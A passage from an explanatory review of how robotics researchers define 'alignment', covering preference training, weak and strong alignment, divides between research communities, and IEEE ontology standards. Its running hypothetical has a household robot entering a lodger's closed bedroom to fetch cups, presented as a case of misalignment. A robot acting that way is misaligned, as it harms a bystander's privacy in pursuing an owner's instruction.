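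McKinlay and colleagues found that authors use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and they suggest a way to distinguish them. Values are the most general, goals apply values to a particular situation, and preferences rank the options. For example, an owner who values hospitality may have the goal of a clean table by seven, and may prefer a clean table to a clean floor if the robot has time for only one. The robot cannot easily infer the value from the goal, because an owner who dislikes ants could have the same goal.

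They sorted the literature into six themes:

- why people study alignment, and with what methods
- what makes it difficult
- values themselves, including how they change
- how people and machines reason with values
- how people and machines work together
- how developers design and test aligned systems

Under the first theme, the researchers looked at the words authors use to explain why the work matters. "Autonomous" and related words ranked highest after the researchers excluded words for the intended result, such as "moral", and for parts of the system, such as "machines". So authors tend to give autonomy as the reason for wanting alignment, even when they disagree about what alignment is.

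The review uses the themes to model alignment as a two-stage process. In "identification and operationalisation", people express their values, somebody reconciles the values of different people, and developers turn the result into something the machine can act on in a given context. In "calibration", people evaluate what the machine does and give feedback, and the machine adjusts. If calibration shows that the first stage missed a value or a person, everybody returns to that stage.

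The model needs a second stage because values and their meanings shift at different speeds. A care robot may have to treat a patient differently from the patient's relatives, and switch as it moves from one room to the next. The people it serves, or what they want from it, may change over a longer period. A society's values change over years or centuries, and by then it may be better to replace the robot than to adjust it.

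This definition treats alignment as a process, whereas Gabriel's targets describe a relation that holds or fails at a particular moment. A robot that is constantly corrected but still breaks plates is going through the process without being aligned. Another robot may match its owner's values perfectly today but have no way to notice when they change. McKinlay and colleagues also write about reaching "an aligned state", so they seem to need both senses.

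### Agreeing on what "blue" means

In research on conversation, alignment means that two speakers come to use words, or the concepts behind them, in the same way. It has little to do with obedience or morals. This older idea comes from studies of human talk, where people who discuss the same objects tend to settle on the same names for them. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (2023) distinguishes it from its own topic, using conversation to find out what a person needs from a supportive AI system.

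Zhang, Sun and Guo (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Conceptual Alignment in Human-Robot Dialogue*, apply the idea to robots. They describe conceptual alignment as something the human and the robot build together, and say that competing interpretations of the term have made it hard to study. Their taxonomy classifies alignment dialogues by what triggers them and by which level or levels of conceptual understanding they concern. They also provide a scheme of dialogue acts, the conversational moves through which the human and the robot reach alignment.

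*A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication* (2014) gives a much older example of the problem. A person refers to a turquoise object on a table as the blue one, and the robot replies that no such object exists, because it has learned to classify turquoise as green. The review calls this a "categorical misalignment error". A human listener would have seen that nothing else on the table could be the blue object and temporarily extended "blue" to include turquoise.

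On Zhang and colleagues' two dimensions, one could say that a failed reference would trigger the repair, and that the repair would concern where a colour category ends. A robot that asked what "tidy" meant before starting work would have a different trigger and a more abstract concept to settle. The robot can make the repair by learning that this person calls turquoise "blue", or the person can make it by learning to say "green" to this robot.

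None of this addresses whether the robot should hand the object over. If the turquoise object is a bottle of drain cleaner and the speaker is four years old, better conceptual alignment makes the outcome worse, because the robot is more likely to give the child the bottle.

Concepts matter for behaviour as well as for conversation. McKinlay and colleagues describe a study in which Sanneman and Shah compared people's goals with a machine's reward function and found two underlying factors, named "feature alignment" and "policy alignment". The review interprets feature alignment as representing what people care about, and policy alignment as giving each thing the right priority. A simple reward function shows why both are necessary. Suppose a robot scores its cleaning as R = w₁ × (dishes cleaned) − w₂ × (dishes broken), but its owner also cares about noise. Adjusting w₁ and w₂ can't make the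 robot take noise into account, because the formula has no term for it. Someone would have to add that term and then give it a suitable weight.

Other researchers in human-robot interaction use "aligned" to mean that a person and a robot share goals. Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Task Goals before Execution*, surveyed 113 people about how household robots and their users should agree on a task before the robot begins. The organisers of *M.I.L.E* (2026), a workshop at IEEE RO-MAN, say that their field has traditionally assumed that people and robots share a goal, and they propose studying cases where the goal is only partly shared. A robot could be aligned with its user in this sense even if their shared goal were harmful, such as burglary.

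### "Aligning" as a way of training

In robot learning, "aligning" often means updating a robot with data about what people like. *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* (2026) defines the alignment problem broadly, as how robots can learn to behave in accordance with human values. But the data it describes are preference labels and demonstrations. The robot uses these to update its policy or a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like a behaviour.

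With preference labels, the usual procedure starts with two attempts at the same task, A and B. A person watches both and marks the better one. After many such comparisons, developers fit a reward model R that makes the recorded choices as likely as possible, commonly with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

If the two attempts score the same, the model predicts an even split. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts people will choose A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the policy further so its behaviour scores higher on R. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons.

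An "aligned" policy in this sense has moved closer to the labellers' choices in the scenes they saw. Unlike most definitions of alignment, this one is measurable. Researchers can show people new pairs of attempts and count how often they prefer the trained policy's attempt. They can't learn from this count whether the labellers would have chosen differently with more information, or whether anyone else in the house would agree with their choices.

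The method also takes a lot of human effort. According to *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, current practice requires a person to supervise constantly, keep giving new feedback and understand perfectly where the robot is misaligned. Even if the robot ends up with a perfect model of what the person wanted, teaching it may have been confusing and exhausting for her.

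Robotics researchers took this approach from language models but have not got as far with it. Sinha and colleagues say that much of the safety of language models comes from training after the initial large-scale stage, while most of the effort in robotics still goes into the initial stage. A robot's mistakes involve real objects and people, whereas a chatbot can produce thousands of bad answers without hurting anybody. Rare accidents, which may matter most, hardly appear in the data. Developers also have to specialise a robot without eroding its general abilities.

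Critics find the word "alignment" misleading even for chatbots. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* reports the view of Kirk and colleagues that it is an "empty signifier", a term with no clear shared meaning that stands for a goal nobody would object to. That criticism seems too strong for preference training itself, because everyone involved can say exactly what the procedure changes. It is fairer when someone concludes that a policy has human values because it wins more comparisons.

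### Weak and strong alignment

A robot might also do the right thing without any grasp of why it is right. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, call this weak alignment. A weakly aligned system behaves well because of how people programmed, trained or instructed it. Strong alignment requires three abilities:

1. understanding what human values are
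2. reasoning about the intentions of people and other agents
3. representing what actions cause

They define "understanding" technically, as having the right semantics for a value, being able to identify the intention behind an action, and having a causal model that predicts physical effects. A system doesn't have to be conscious or think as people do to understand in this sense.

Weak alignment may be enough for what they call simple values. Developers can define privacy as not disclosing certain types of personal data, list the types, and have the system protect them. Nobody can write such a list for dignity, because people disagree about what it is and can violate it in endless ways. A care robot could follow a rule against reading out a patient's medical records, but its developers couldn't write a rule for every way it might humiliate him.

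To illustrate the difference, Khamassi and colleagues gave seven prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in late 2023 and early 2024. Three prompts mentioned dignity explicitly, such as one asking whether a policeman had violated a man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement. All three chatbots handled these prompts. In the other four, the problem was implicit or indirect. One described a wealthy family on a picnic who are missing a pole for their canopy and have two servants take turns holding up the corner, and asked how often the servants should swap. ChatGPT and Copilot proposed a schedule, such as every 15 to 30 minutes, and added that the family should look after the servants' comfort. The researchers judged that both chatbots had missed that the family was using a person as a pole. Across the four prompts, they recorded one success, two mixed results and nine failures.

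Those chatbots are now several generations old, so we can infer almost nothing about current systems from their scores. The design of the test is still useful because it separates explaining a value on request from noticing that it is at stake. The scoring is more debatable. Gemini once refused to give a schedule on the grounds that nobody should do physical labour while others relax. The researchers counted this as a fallacy because waiters do that. Their answer relies on Kant's principle that one must not treat people merely as means. Someone could understand the principle and still think that holding a pole for twenty minutes is dull but legitimate paid work. A "failure" on this prompt could therefore be a disagreement about dignity rather than a lack of understanding.

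The term "strong alignment" is also confusing. Khamassi and colleagues admit that a system could meet all three conditions for it and still be misaligned, because it ranked values differently or intended to misalign. Strong alignment is therefore a set of abilities that make good behaviour possible in unfamiliar situations, and a strongly aligned robot could behave worse than a weakly aligned one.

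They also examined word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. The software treats two words as more similar the more closely their lists point in the same direction. In an OpenAI embedding model, one of the five nearest neighbours of "fairness" was "farness", which resembles it only in spelling. This is weak evidence about chatbots because it tests isolated words in an embedding model, while a chatbot processes words in context.

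They argue more broadly that a system trained only on which words tend to follow others has no causal model of the world. They imagine a person in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese using only a dictionary of word-transition probabilities. The argument applies less directly to robots, which have cameras and can record what happens after they push a glass. But a robot that learns mainly from recordings of experts succeeding may rarely see a glass fall.

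Later work has made little use of the distinction. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), which presents the purpose framework, lists in its references a then unpublished manuscript by Khamassi and Chatila on strong or weak alignment. Chatila and Khamassi restated the distinction in an interview for CNRS News' *AI needs to align with human values* (2025), and the article calls it an open question whether anyone can build a strongly aligned system.

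The same article shows how easily the word's meaning shifts. Chatila explains alignment with the example of a robot that has to reach the edge of a table quickly while avoiding obstacles, and that knocks an object out of the way instead of going round it. The 2024 paper had explicitly excluded that kind of case. It said that doing the task people intended requires understanding the task but no knowledge of human values.

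By October 2026, Chatila had co-authored a paper with van Lier and colleagues that argues nearly the opposite and doesn't cite the 2024 paper. They say that current approaches leave the system itself to work out the right action, which would take technical sophistication that may be impossible to achieve. They would rather have people anticipate what a robot might do and arrange its surroundings accordingly. Part of their case concerns machines that are full moral agents, with duties and accountability, and strong alignment doesn't require that much. But their objection to relying on the system's own judgment still applies, because a strongly aligned robot has to recognise for itself when a value is at risk.

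### One robot, several verdicts

Anna owns a flat and a household robot, and rents a room to Ben. She trained the robot by comparing pairs of its attempts at clearing up, usually picking the one that left more clean cups. Its reward model now gives half a point per clean cup. One morning she tells it to wash every dirty cup in the flat. The robot washes six from the kitchen, then opens Ben's door while he is asleep and takes two more from beside his bed.

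So far the robot is aligned. Its behaviour agrees with Anna's instruction, because those cups were dirty and in the flat. It also agrees with her intention, since Ben hoards cups and she had his in mind. She and the robot would call the same objects dirty cups, so their concepts match. The reward model scores eight clean cups one point higher than six, so it predicts a 73% chance that she would prefer this attempt to one that stopped at the kitchen, and she does prefer it.

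Ben wakes up with a robot at his bedside. Like most people, he thinks a lodger's closed door deserves respect. Sinha and colleagues would call the robot misaligned, because it violated the values of someone its behaviour affects. On Gabriel's definition, whether it is misaligned depends on who defines the values. Anna may feel she can send her robot anywhere in her own flat. More preference training won't help as long as she does all the comparing, because she will keep choosing eight cups over six.

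Ben complains, and Anna adds a rule that the robot must never open a closed bedroom door. McKinlay and colleagues would call this calibration, which here identifies Ben as a person the first stage left out. Khamassi and colleagues would say the robot is now weakly aligned with Ben's privacy, since it protects him only in the cases the rule covers. The next Saturday he leaves the door ajar for the cat, and the robot rolls in. A strongly aligned robot would have to represent what privacy is, infer why Ben usually shuts his door, and predict what would happen if it went in. Even that robot might take the cups if it ranked clean cups above his privacy.

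## Why do researchers on the same robots use different words?

The people who would disagree about Anna's robot mostly come from different research communities. Each community began with its own question and chose words to suit it, long before any robot could collect cups. At least six of these communities now study autonomous robots.

| Community | Question it began with | What it examines | Where it mostly publishes |
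|---|---|---|---|
| Control and robot safety | How can a machine stay stable when nobody knows exactly how it will respond? | A controller and the machine it drives | Control journals and the ICRA and IROS robotics conferences |
| Human-robot interaction | How do people and robots deal with each other? | An encounter between a person and a robot | The HRI and RO-MAN conferences and specialist journals |
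| Developmental robotics | Could a robot build up skills the way a child does? | A learner over a long period | Specialist venues such as *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems* |
| Machine ethics | Could a machine follow an ethical theory? | A decision with moral consequences | Scattered across computing and philosophy |
| AI alignment | How can people keep control of a system more capable than they are? | A trained model and its objective | Machine-learning conferences, preprints and online forums |
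| Security of cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment) | How could an attacker cause physical damage through a computer? | A route from an attacker to a motor | Security, vehicle and general computing journals |

The table is simplified, and many researchers belong in more than one row. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, date adaptive control to the 1960s, when engineers wanted aircraft and factory controllers that kept working as conditions changed. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety research, which includes most alignment work, to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines far more intelligent than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned such worries into five technical problems.

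### A running robot with two goals

Researchers from two communities can study the same robot but try to solve different problems. Vernade and colleagues use the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, to explain control theory and reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning researcher wants it to run as far as possible within a time limit and doesn't prescribe how the legs should move. A control engineer often starts with a desired angle for each joint at each moment and wants the difference between the desired and actual angles to shrink to zero. If the robot stumbled forward very fast, the first researcher would consider it a success and the second a failure.

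They also accept different evidence. Control engineers typically expect a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the system will stay stable or safe. One kind is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the robot a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises while the controller is running. Finding such a function can take a lot of skill, but it guarantees that a robot that starts near the target will stay near it. Reinforcement learning researchers usually judge a method by its scores on standard benchmarks.

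Vernade and colleagues attribute this difference to where the two fields developed. Reinforcement learning developed in simulators, where a robot can fall over a million times with little consequence. Control engineers worked on real aircraft and industrial plants, so they put stability first and often regarded optimal performance as a luxury.

Control engineers bring the same habits to problems involving people. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), a paper on robot control, names human-robot interaction as one of two areas that stand out in robot safety, and emphasises perception, planning and control that can respond quickly to unpredictable human behaviour. In the control problem, the person is more like an obstacle that moves without warning. An interaction researcher would also want to know what the person expected and whether they trusted the robot.

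### What the surveys of robot safety leave out

The divisions also show up in what researchers choose to review. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, sort earlier surveys into six strands:

- robot cybersecurity and safe human-robot interaction
- security of cyber-physical systems
- safety of autonomous vehicles
- physical attacks on perception, such as printed patches that fool a camera
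- safety of language models and software agents
- safety of embodied AI, meaning learned systems that act through a body

They score 24 earlier surveys, including two general ones on embodied AI for contrast. Four scores concern layers of a robot: its physical parts, its operating system and message-passing software, its perception and decision algorithms, and its cloud services and data. The others cover benchmarks, risks that spread between layers, and behavioural safety, which concerns harm from a robot's decisions rather than from a broken part.

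Feng and colleagues say that earlier surveys leave four gaps. No survey rigorously covers all four layers. Surveys of robots and cyber-physical systems rarely discuss values or bad decisions, while surveys of language-model agents discuss manipulated instructions but contain little about the physical consequences. Few surveys classify the risks that spread between layers, and none systematically brings together safety benchmarks for embodied systems across the layers.

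The scores are good evidence for the second gap. None of the 13 surveys on robots, cyber-physical systems and vehicles covers behavioural safety systematically, and none of the three on language models and agents covers the physical parts or the operating software at all. The first gap is more doubtful, because in the same table a 2025 study of embodied AI governance by Xu and colleagues is scored as covering all four layers systematically. Feng and colleagues also did the scoring themselves and gave full marks only to their own survey.

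Researchers often conflate safety, which traditionally concerns accidental faults, with security, which concerns deliberate attacks. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. The distinction helps decide who is to blame, but a robot may not be able to make it, because an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same phantom obstacle.

Feng and colleagues define a safe embodied system as one that remains controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned despite faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and errors in its model. This definition makes alignment part of safety, whereas Sinha and colleagues treat misalignment as its own category alongside physical and semantic hazards. A robot that annoys its owner without endangering anyone could therefore count as unsafe in the first survey but only misaligned in the second.

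According to Li and colleagues, fragmentation makes results hard to reproduce, compare or build on. A weakness found on one type of robot often doesn't carry over to another, and the field has no widely adopted classification of failures or set of stress tests that works across types. It is also unclear how to apply a lesson from warehouse robots to a humanoid that assists people.

The complaint about a missing common vocabulary is plausible and comes from people who have read much of the literature, but they don't count failed reproductions or comparisons. Much of the difficulty is also physical, because a drone and a kitchen arm move differently and can hurt people in different ways, whatever words their developers use. A shared definition of failure would at least show whether two teams had run the same test.

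### Counting co-authors and keywords

Bibliometric studies, which analyse publication records, can show whether research communities are separate. None of the studies below covers robot alignment. The two most detailed concern the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses on fairness, accountability and present harms.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, none of them a robotics conference. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. They labelled authors as safety or ethics researchers by the keywords in their papers, then looked at who had written with whom. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1% of collaborations were within the same group.

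That number can't be an average of the two camps' figures, because it is higher than both (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics). It probably leaves out links to authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the network.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the camps fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any divide. A better sign of separation is the share of pairs with one author from each camp that were connected within five steps. It was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, which is a real but fairly modest gap.

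Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the content of 3,555 papers rather than their authorship. About half the papers were from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

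The researchers checked 272 of the papers. Their initial agreement with the model was moderate at best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final ratings are less independent than they look. "Disengaged" also sounds worse than it is, because a paper on bias in loan decisions would count as disengaged if it never discussed AI safety, even if it had no reason to.

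*Human-Centered AI and Autonomy in Robotics* (Casini, Ducange and colleagues, 2025) mapped the keywords of 2,564 papers on AI in autonomous robots published between 2000 and 2024. The map had no isolated clusters, and every topic was at most two steps from every other. This is decent evidence that robotics researchers work on connected topics, but it can't show that they mean the same things by their words. If one paper uses "autonomous" for a robot without an operator and another uses it for a robot that picks its own goals, the shared keyword still brings them closer together on the map. Alignment is not among the themes the paper reports.

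Only the oldest of these studies searched major robotics conferences for words about ethics. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, examined the titles of 110,108 papers, including 34,373 from ICRA and IROS. At the leading AI and robotics conferences, ethics words never appeared more than about 12 times per thousand titles. Their list of ethics words did not include "alignment" or "safety". They also had to drop "control", because robotics papers generally use it for control systems rather than human control over machines. The study predates nearly all work on language models in robots.

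### Testing six possible causes

The best-supported explanation is that the fields have separate origins. Control theory and reinforcement learning both build on the mathematics of dynamic programming, but Vernade and colleagues document how they developed different notation, aims and standards of evidence. Some of the separation between AI and control was deliberate. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, recount that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract funding and to set his programme apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, which studied feedback and control.

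Some research communities are known to publish in separate venues, but it is an inference that this affects their vocabulary. About 37% of the articles included in *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) came from the HRI and RO-MAN conferences. Most of the 142 papers reviewed in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) came from those two conferences and one specialist journal. However, *ACM Computing Surveys* published five of the surveys that Feng and colleagues scored, and these came from four different strands, so sharing a venue does not seem to be enough to give researchers common topics, let alone a common vocabulary.

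Researchers may also use different words because they work with different robots and tasks. Li and colleagues report that results often fail to carry over between types of robot. This suggests that words such as "failure" come to mean different things for different robots. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the two communities that study the Half-Cheetah describe the same robot differently.

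Language-model methods came late to robotics, and there is clearer evidence of when they arrived than of what effect they had. The three surveys of language models and agents that Feng and colleagues scored date from 2023 to 2025, while the three on cyber-physical systems date from 2017 to 2019. Alignment vocabulary probably reached many roboticists along with the models. But the models' late arrival can't explain older divisions, since *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) already described the control and reinforcement learning communities as "practically disjoint".

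Researchers may also use different words because they are rewarded for naming new frameworks, but this explanation is harder to test. LaCroix and colleagues argue that institutions reward terms with both a broad, appealing sense and a narrow technical one. For example, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but researchers often measure it through something much narrower, such as a reward model. If critics object that a system is not in harmony with anyone, its developers can fall back on the technical definition. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

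*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes how such words persist. Once a researcher gives a suggestive everyday word a technical meaning, later authors will confuse readers whether they keep the word or replace it. Both papers argue from examples, and neither measures whether a new name brings more citations or money.

Researchers can also have good reasons to create a new framework. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their four-part definition of safety overlaps substantially with an older framework called RICE (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality). They made recoverability a separate category because physical actions are typically irreversible. A robot that breaks a glass can't undo it the way a chatbot can retract a sentence. So while it is documented that new frameworks keep appearing, the claim that career or funding rewards produce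 them is only an inference.

Disagreement about values is documented in AI generally, but only inferred for robotics. Roytburg and Miller say that AI safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Shared definitions would not settle this disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that the two fields overlap most directly on value alignment, where some critics question whether anyone can combine many people's conflicting values into a single target.

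Open conflict is rare, however. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified only 32 papers as radical confrontation. They also had a model label the positions taken in the 163 papers that were not disengaged. Only 1.36% of the 1,254 labels recorded a paper contesting a risk or a remedy. Most of the separation they measured seems to reflect researchers pursuing their own work more than open disagreement.

### When the same word means two things

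Control theory and reinforcement learning offer the clearest case of two words for one thing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) matches their terms one by one. A control engineer's controller sends inputs to the robot and minimises a cost, while a reinforcement learning researcher's policy chooses actions and maximises a reward. If c is the cost at each step and r = −c is the reward, the two totals differ only in sign:

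J = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] = −V

Here J is the expected total cost and V is the expected total reward, with γ discounting later steps as before. Suppose a robot arm reaches for a plate, and its costs over three steps are 4, 1 and 0. With γ = 0.9, J is 4.9 and V is −4.9. The behaviour that minimises J also maximises V. If a programmer confused the two and maximised the cost, the arm would stay as far from the plate as it could, and somebody would probably notice the mistake quickly.

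Other pairs of terms match only in certain cases. A Lyapunov function certifies stability, while the cost-to-go, the total future cost, measures performance. For a linear system with quadratic costs and no discounting, the lowest achievable cost-to-go is also a Lyapunov function. If a robot's remaining cost is 10 and it incurs 3 at this step, 7 remains, so the cost-to-go falls as the robot approaches its target. But in general, a control engineer can't assume that a policy with a good score is stable.

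Machine ethics has a longer list of apparent synonyms. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) used eight search terms, including "roboethics", "artificial morality" and "value alignment", on the grounds that researchers have used them interchangeably for putting ethical theories into machines. Anyone who searched for only one of the terms could miss relevant work. But McKinlay and colleagues treat machine ethics and value alignment as closely related but separate fields. Merging them could also mislead, since aligning a robot can involve preferences that aren't ethical theories, such as an owner wanting her cups stacked upside down.

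"Alignment" is the best example of one word with two meanings. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), it often means fitting a policy or its control interface to a particular robot. According to the paper, the outputs of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, must be aligned with the target robot's controller. Anna's robot could have been fully aligned in this sense when it entered Ben's room. Feng and colleagues add "action-feasibility alignment", which means checking whether a planned action satisfies physical constraints.

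Using one word for two things probably does more damage than using two words for one thing. Readers can look up an unfamiliar word, but they may misunderstand a familiar one without realising it. A reviewer who pooled results on "robot alignment" could average how well a policy fits a robotic arm with how well it serves the people in the house, and the result would look normal. Kim and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the contradictory findings on autonomy and trust. *Rigor in AI* (2025) lists "value alignment" among terms with competing definitions that often remain vague, which makes such mistakes harder to catch. But nobody seems to have measured how often either kind of confusion leads to a wrong conclusion.

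Translating terms between control and reinforcement learning helps, but the history of the two fields suggests that it isn't enough. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* set out to give the two communities a language to begin talking. Three years later, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) offered them a common vocabulary and shared benchmarks. Vernade and colleagues still found a significant gap in 2026, although they also say the fields are converging as control engineers use more data and reinforcement learning researchers work on more physical machines. Their joint method for the Half-Cheetah keeps both fields' goals by using reinforcement learning for the high-level planning that makes the robot run fast, and an adaptive controller to keep the joints on track when the robot's physical behaviour changes.

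## What have standards bodies done to settle the vocabulary of robotics?

Tutorials and surveys have not given control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers a common vocabulary. Standards bodies use a more formal process, in which a committee of people from companies, universities and governments debates each definition until enough members accept it. The body then publishes the result as a numbered standard that anyone can cite. Researchers can ignore the standard, because most technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

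### From study group to ballot

Much of the work on robot terms is done at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes standards. Its standard on autonomous robots, IEEE 1872.2, went through the usual steps for developing a standard. Olszewska, Carbonera and colleagues report in *Ontology for Autonomous Robotics* that the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society approved a study group in 2016. A study group finds out whether a standard would attract enough interest and resources. If so, it asks the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) to authorise a project, and a working group then writes a draft.

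Gonçalves, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues describe the last stage of the standard's development in *IEEE Standard for Autonomous Robotics Ontology*. In April 2021, the working group's voting members sent their draft to ballot, and the society's standards committee agreed shortly afterwards. People who had registered an interest in the project could join the group that would vote on the draft. Editors checked the draft in May, and the ballot opened in June.

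The IEEE worked on its standard for representing robot tasks for more than seven years, from February 2017 to June 2024 (IEEE, 2024). Vision-language-action models did not exist when the project began.

Definitions also need revising. Work on replacing the 2021 ISO robotics vocabulary began in October 2024 and led to a draft in February 2026, according to *Robotics* (2026), a project page from DIN, the German standards institute.

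### Building a small ontology

ISO's robotics vocabulary is a glossary that explains each term in ordinary language. Its definition of autonomy mentions "intended tasks" but does not specify who must intend them, so two readers may interpret it differently.

The IEEE groups wanted something stricter, so they wrote ontologies. In engineering, an ontology is a formal list of concepts, definitions and relations that people and machines can share. It does more than a taxonomy, which only sorts things into kinds, such as vacuums under robots and robots under devices.

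A very small ontology for Anna's household robot could start with three classes, or kinds of thing: Robot, Operator and Task. Anna is an Operator, her robot is a Robot, and washing cups is a Task. The ontology also needs relations between members of these classes. "Performs" links a robot to a task, and "assigns" links an operator to a task.

So far this is only a labelled diagram. An axiom adds a rule that must always hold, for example that robots perform only tasks that an operator has assigned:

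∀r ∀t [Robot(r) ∧ Task(t) ∧ performs(r, t) → ∃o (Operator(o) ∧ assigns(o, t))]

In words, for every robot r and task t, if r performs t, then there is some operator o who assigned t.

If the robot spends the night balancing spoons and somebody records this as a task it performs, software that reasons with the ontology will infer that an operator assigned it, even though nobody did. The software won't report an error, because ontology software normally treats a missing fact as unknown, not false. It will find a contradiction only if somebody adds the fact that no operator assigned the task.

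The ontology's developers can either drop the axiom and accept that robots sometimes perform tasks nobody gave them, or keep it and say that balancing spoons isn't a task. If they keep it, they need another word for what the robot was doing all night. They might never have noticed the problem if they had been writing a glossary.

Bayat, Bermejo-Alonso and colleagues argue in *Requirements for Building an Ontology for Autonomous Robots* that an ontology limits the possible interpretations of a term much more tightly than a list of natural-language definitions does. This is true of how the terms relate to each other. But none of the axioms above determines whether Anna assigns a task when she mutters that the cups are filthy, and people will still have to agree on that in ordinary language.

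A robot can also reason with an ontology, which it can't do with a glossary. IEEE SA's *Advancing Autonomous Robot Development and Adoption Through Standards* gives the example of a robot that navigates by laser. If the laser breaks, the robot suspends every concept involving it and looks for a substitute, such as a camera. The ontology also records that the camera is slower, so the robot reduces its speed. If the laser starts working again, the robot switches back.

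### What the IEEE ontologies define

The IEEE effort began with a study group in early 2011. It applied for official status that September and received it in November, according to Paull, Severac and colleagues in *Towards An Ontology for Autonomous Robots*. The new working group had four sub-groups of more than 30 people each, covering autonomous robots, service robots, industrial robots, and the general concepts and methods that the other three would share. In practice, everyone concentrated on a common core until 2015.

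That core became IEEE 1872-2015. Its main part is the Core Ontology for Robotics and Automation (CORA), whose three major concepts are robot, robot group and robotic system. A robot group, such as a robot football team, is a set of robots organised to achieve at least one common goal. A robotic system consists of robots and the environment that supports them. Three smaller ontologies cover position and orientation, the roles of robot parts, and general notions such as design and interaction.

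CORA's definition of "robot" is deliberately broad. A robot must be a device and an agent, and it may act by itself or under another agent's control, but the definition doesn't specify what would be sufficient to make something a robot. The telepresence screen on wheels could therefore be a robot under CORA, whereas ISO's draft vocabulary classes a teleoperated manipulator as only a "robotic device". Bayat and colleagues concede that the 2015 ontologies are too broad to use directly in a working system. Developers first have to extend them for their own field.

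The autonomous robots sub-group did this in IEEE 1872.2-2021. Its members understood autonomy as the ability to perform desired tasks in unstructured environments without continuous explicit human guidance, which is close to ISO's robotics definition. The standard's concepts include:

- the object-centred environment, which is everything in an event that could interact with a particular object
- interaction, which is how the objects in an event, and the relationships between them, change during it
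- manifested behaviour, which is how one object and its relationships to the others change
- function, which is what a robot is supposed to do

Gonçalves and colleagues illustrate these with two robots making coffee. One has two arms but is fixed to a table and can't reach the cup, which is on a shelf. The other drives to the shelf, picks up the cup and puts it within the first robot's reach. Each robot has its own description of its surroundings, so they need common terms to tell each other where the cup is and which robot will do what. The second robot's manifested behaviour includes its change of location and the moments when it touches and releases the cup.

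The group first had to sort out a lot of ordinary usage. Olszewska and colleagues, who describe an earlier stage of the work, list four senses of "behaviour", three each of "function" and "goal", and two of "task", marking each sense with a small letter to show which one they mean. They also admit that roboticists often use "task" for both what the operator wants and what the robot does.

The IEEE 7007-2021 standard covers ethics. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard's five ontologies. One supplies basic concepts such as agent and plan. The other four deal with norms and ethical principles, personal data, explanations, and what happens when an agent violates a norm.

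Their main example is a robot that advises rescue teams during floods. It has an obligation to send emergency services to high-risk areas and a prohibition on evacuating people into unsafe areas. If an area is unsafe, an evacuation would take people there, and the prohibition applies to that evacuation, the software marks the prohibition as activated and the evacuation as disabled.

The working group left the choice of norms to the people who use the standard, but it did take one ethical position. The axioms make it impossible to hold an autonomous system responsible for a violation if it acted alone. If a care robot dispenses medicine late because somebody assembled it badly, a user of the ontology can assign responsibility to the company that designed it, but not to the robot. The reasons Houghtaling and colleagues give include robots' lack of legal personality and moral agency. Most people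 would probably agree about today's robots, but someone who disagrees can't say so in this vocabulary without changing its axioms.

The threshold for ethical behaviour is also low. Houghtaling and colleagues say that a simple factory robot programmed to stop when it detects movement can count as choosing its plans under a kind of duty-based ethics.

### How close the ontologies come to alignment

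The working groups' accounts of these standards include no concept for agreement between a robot's objectives and a person's, although three pairs of concepts come close.

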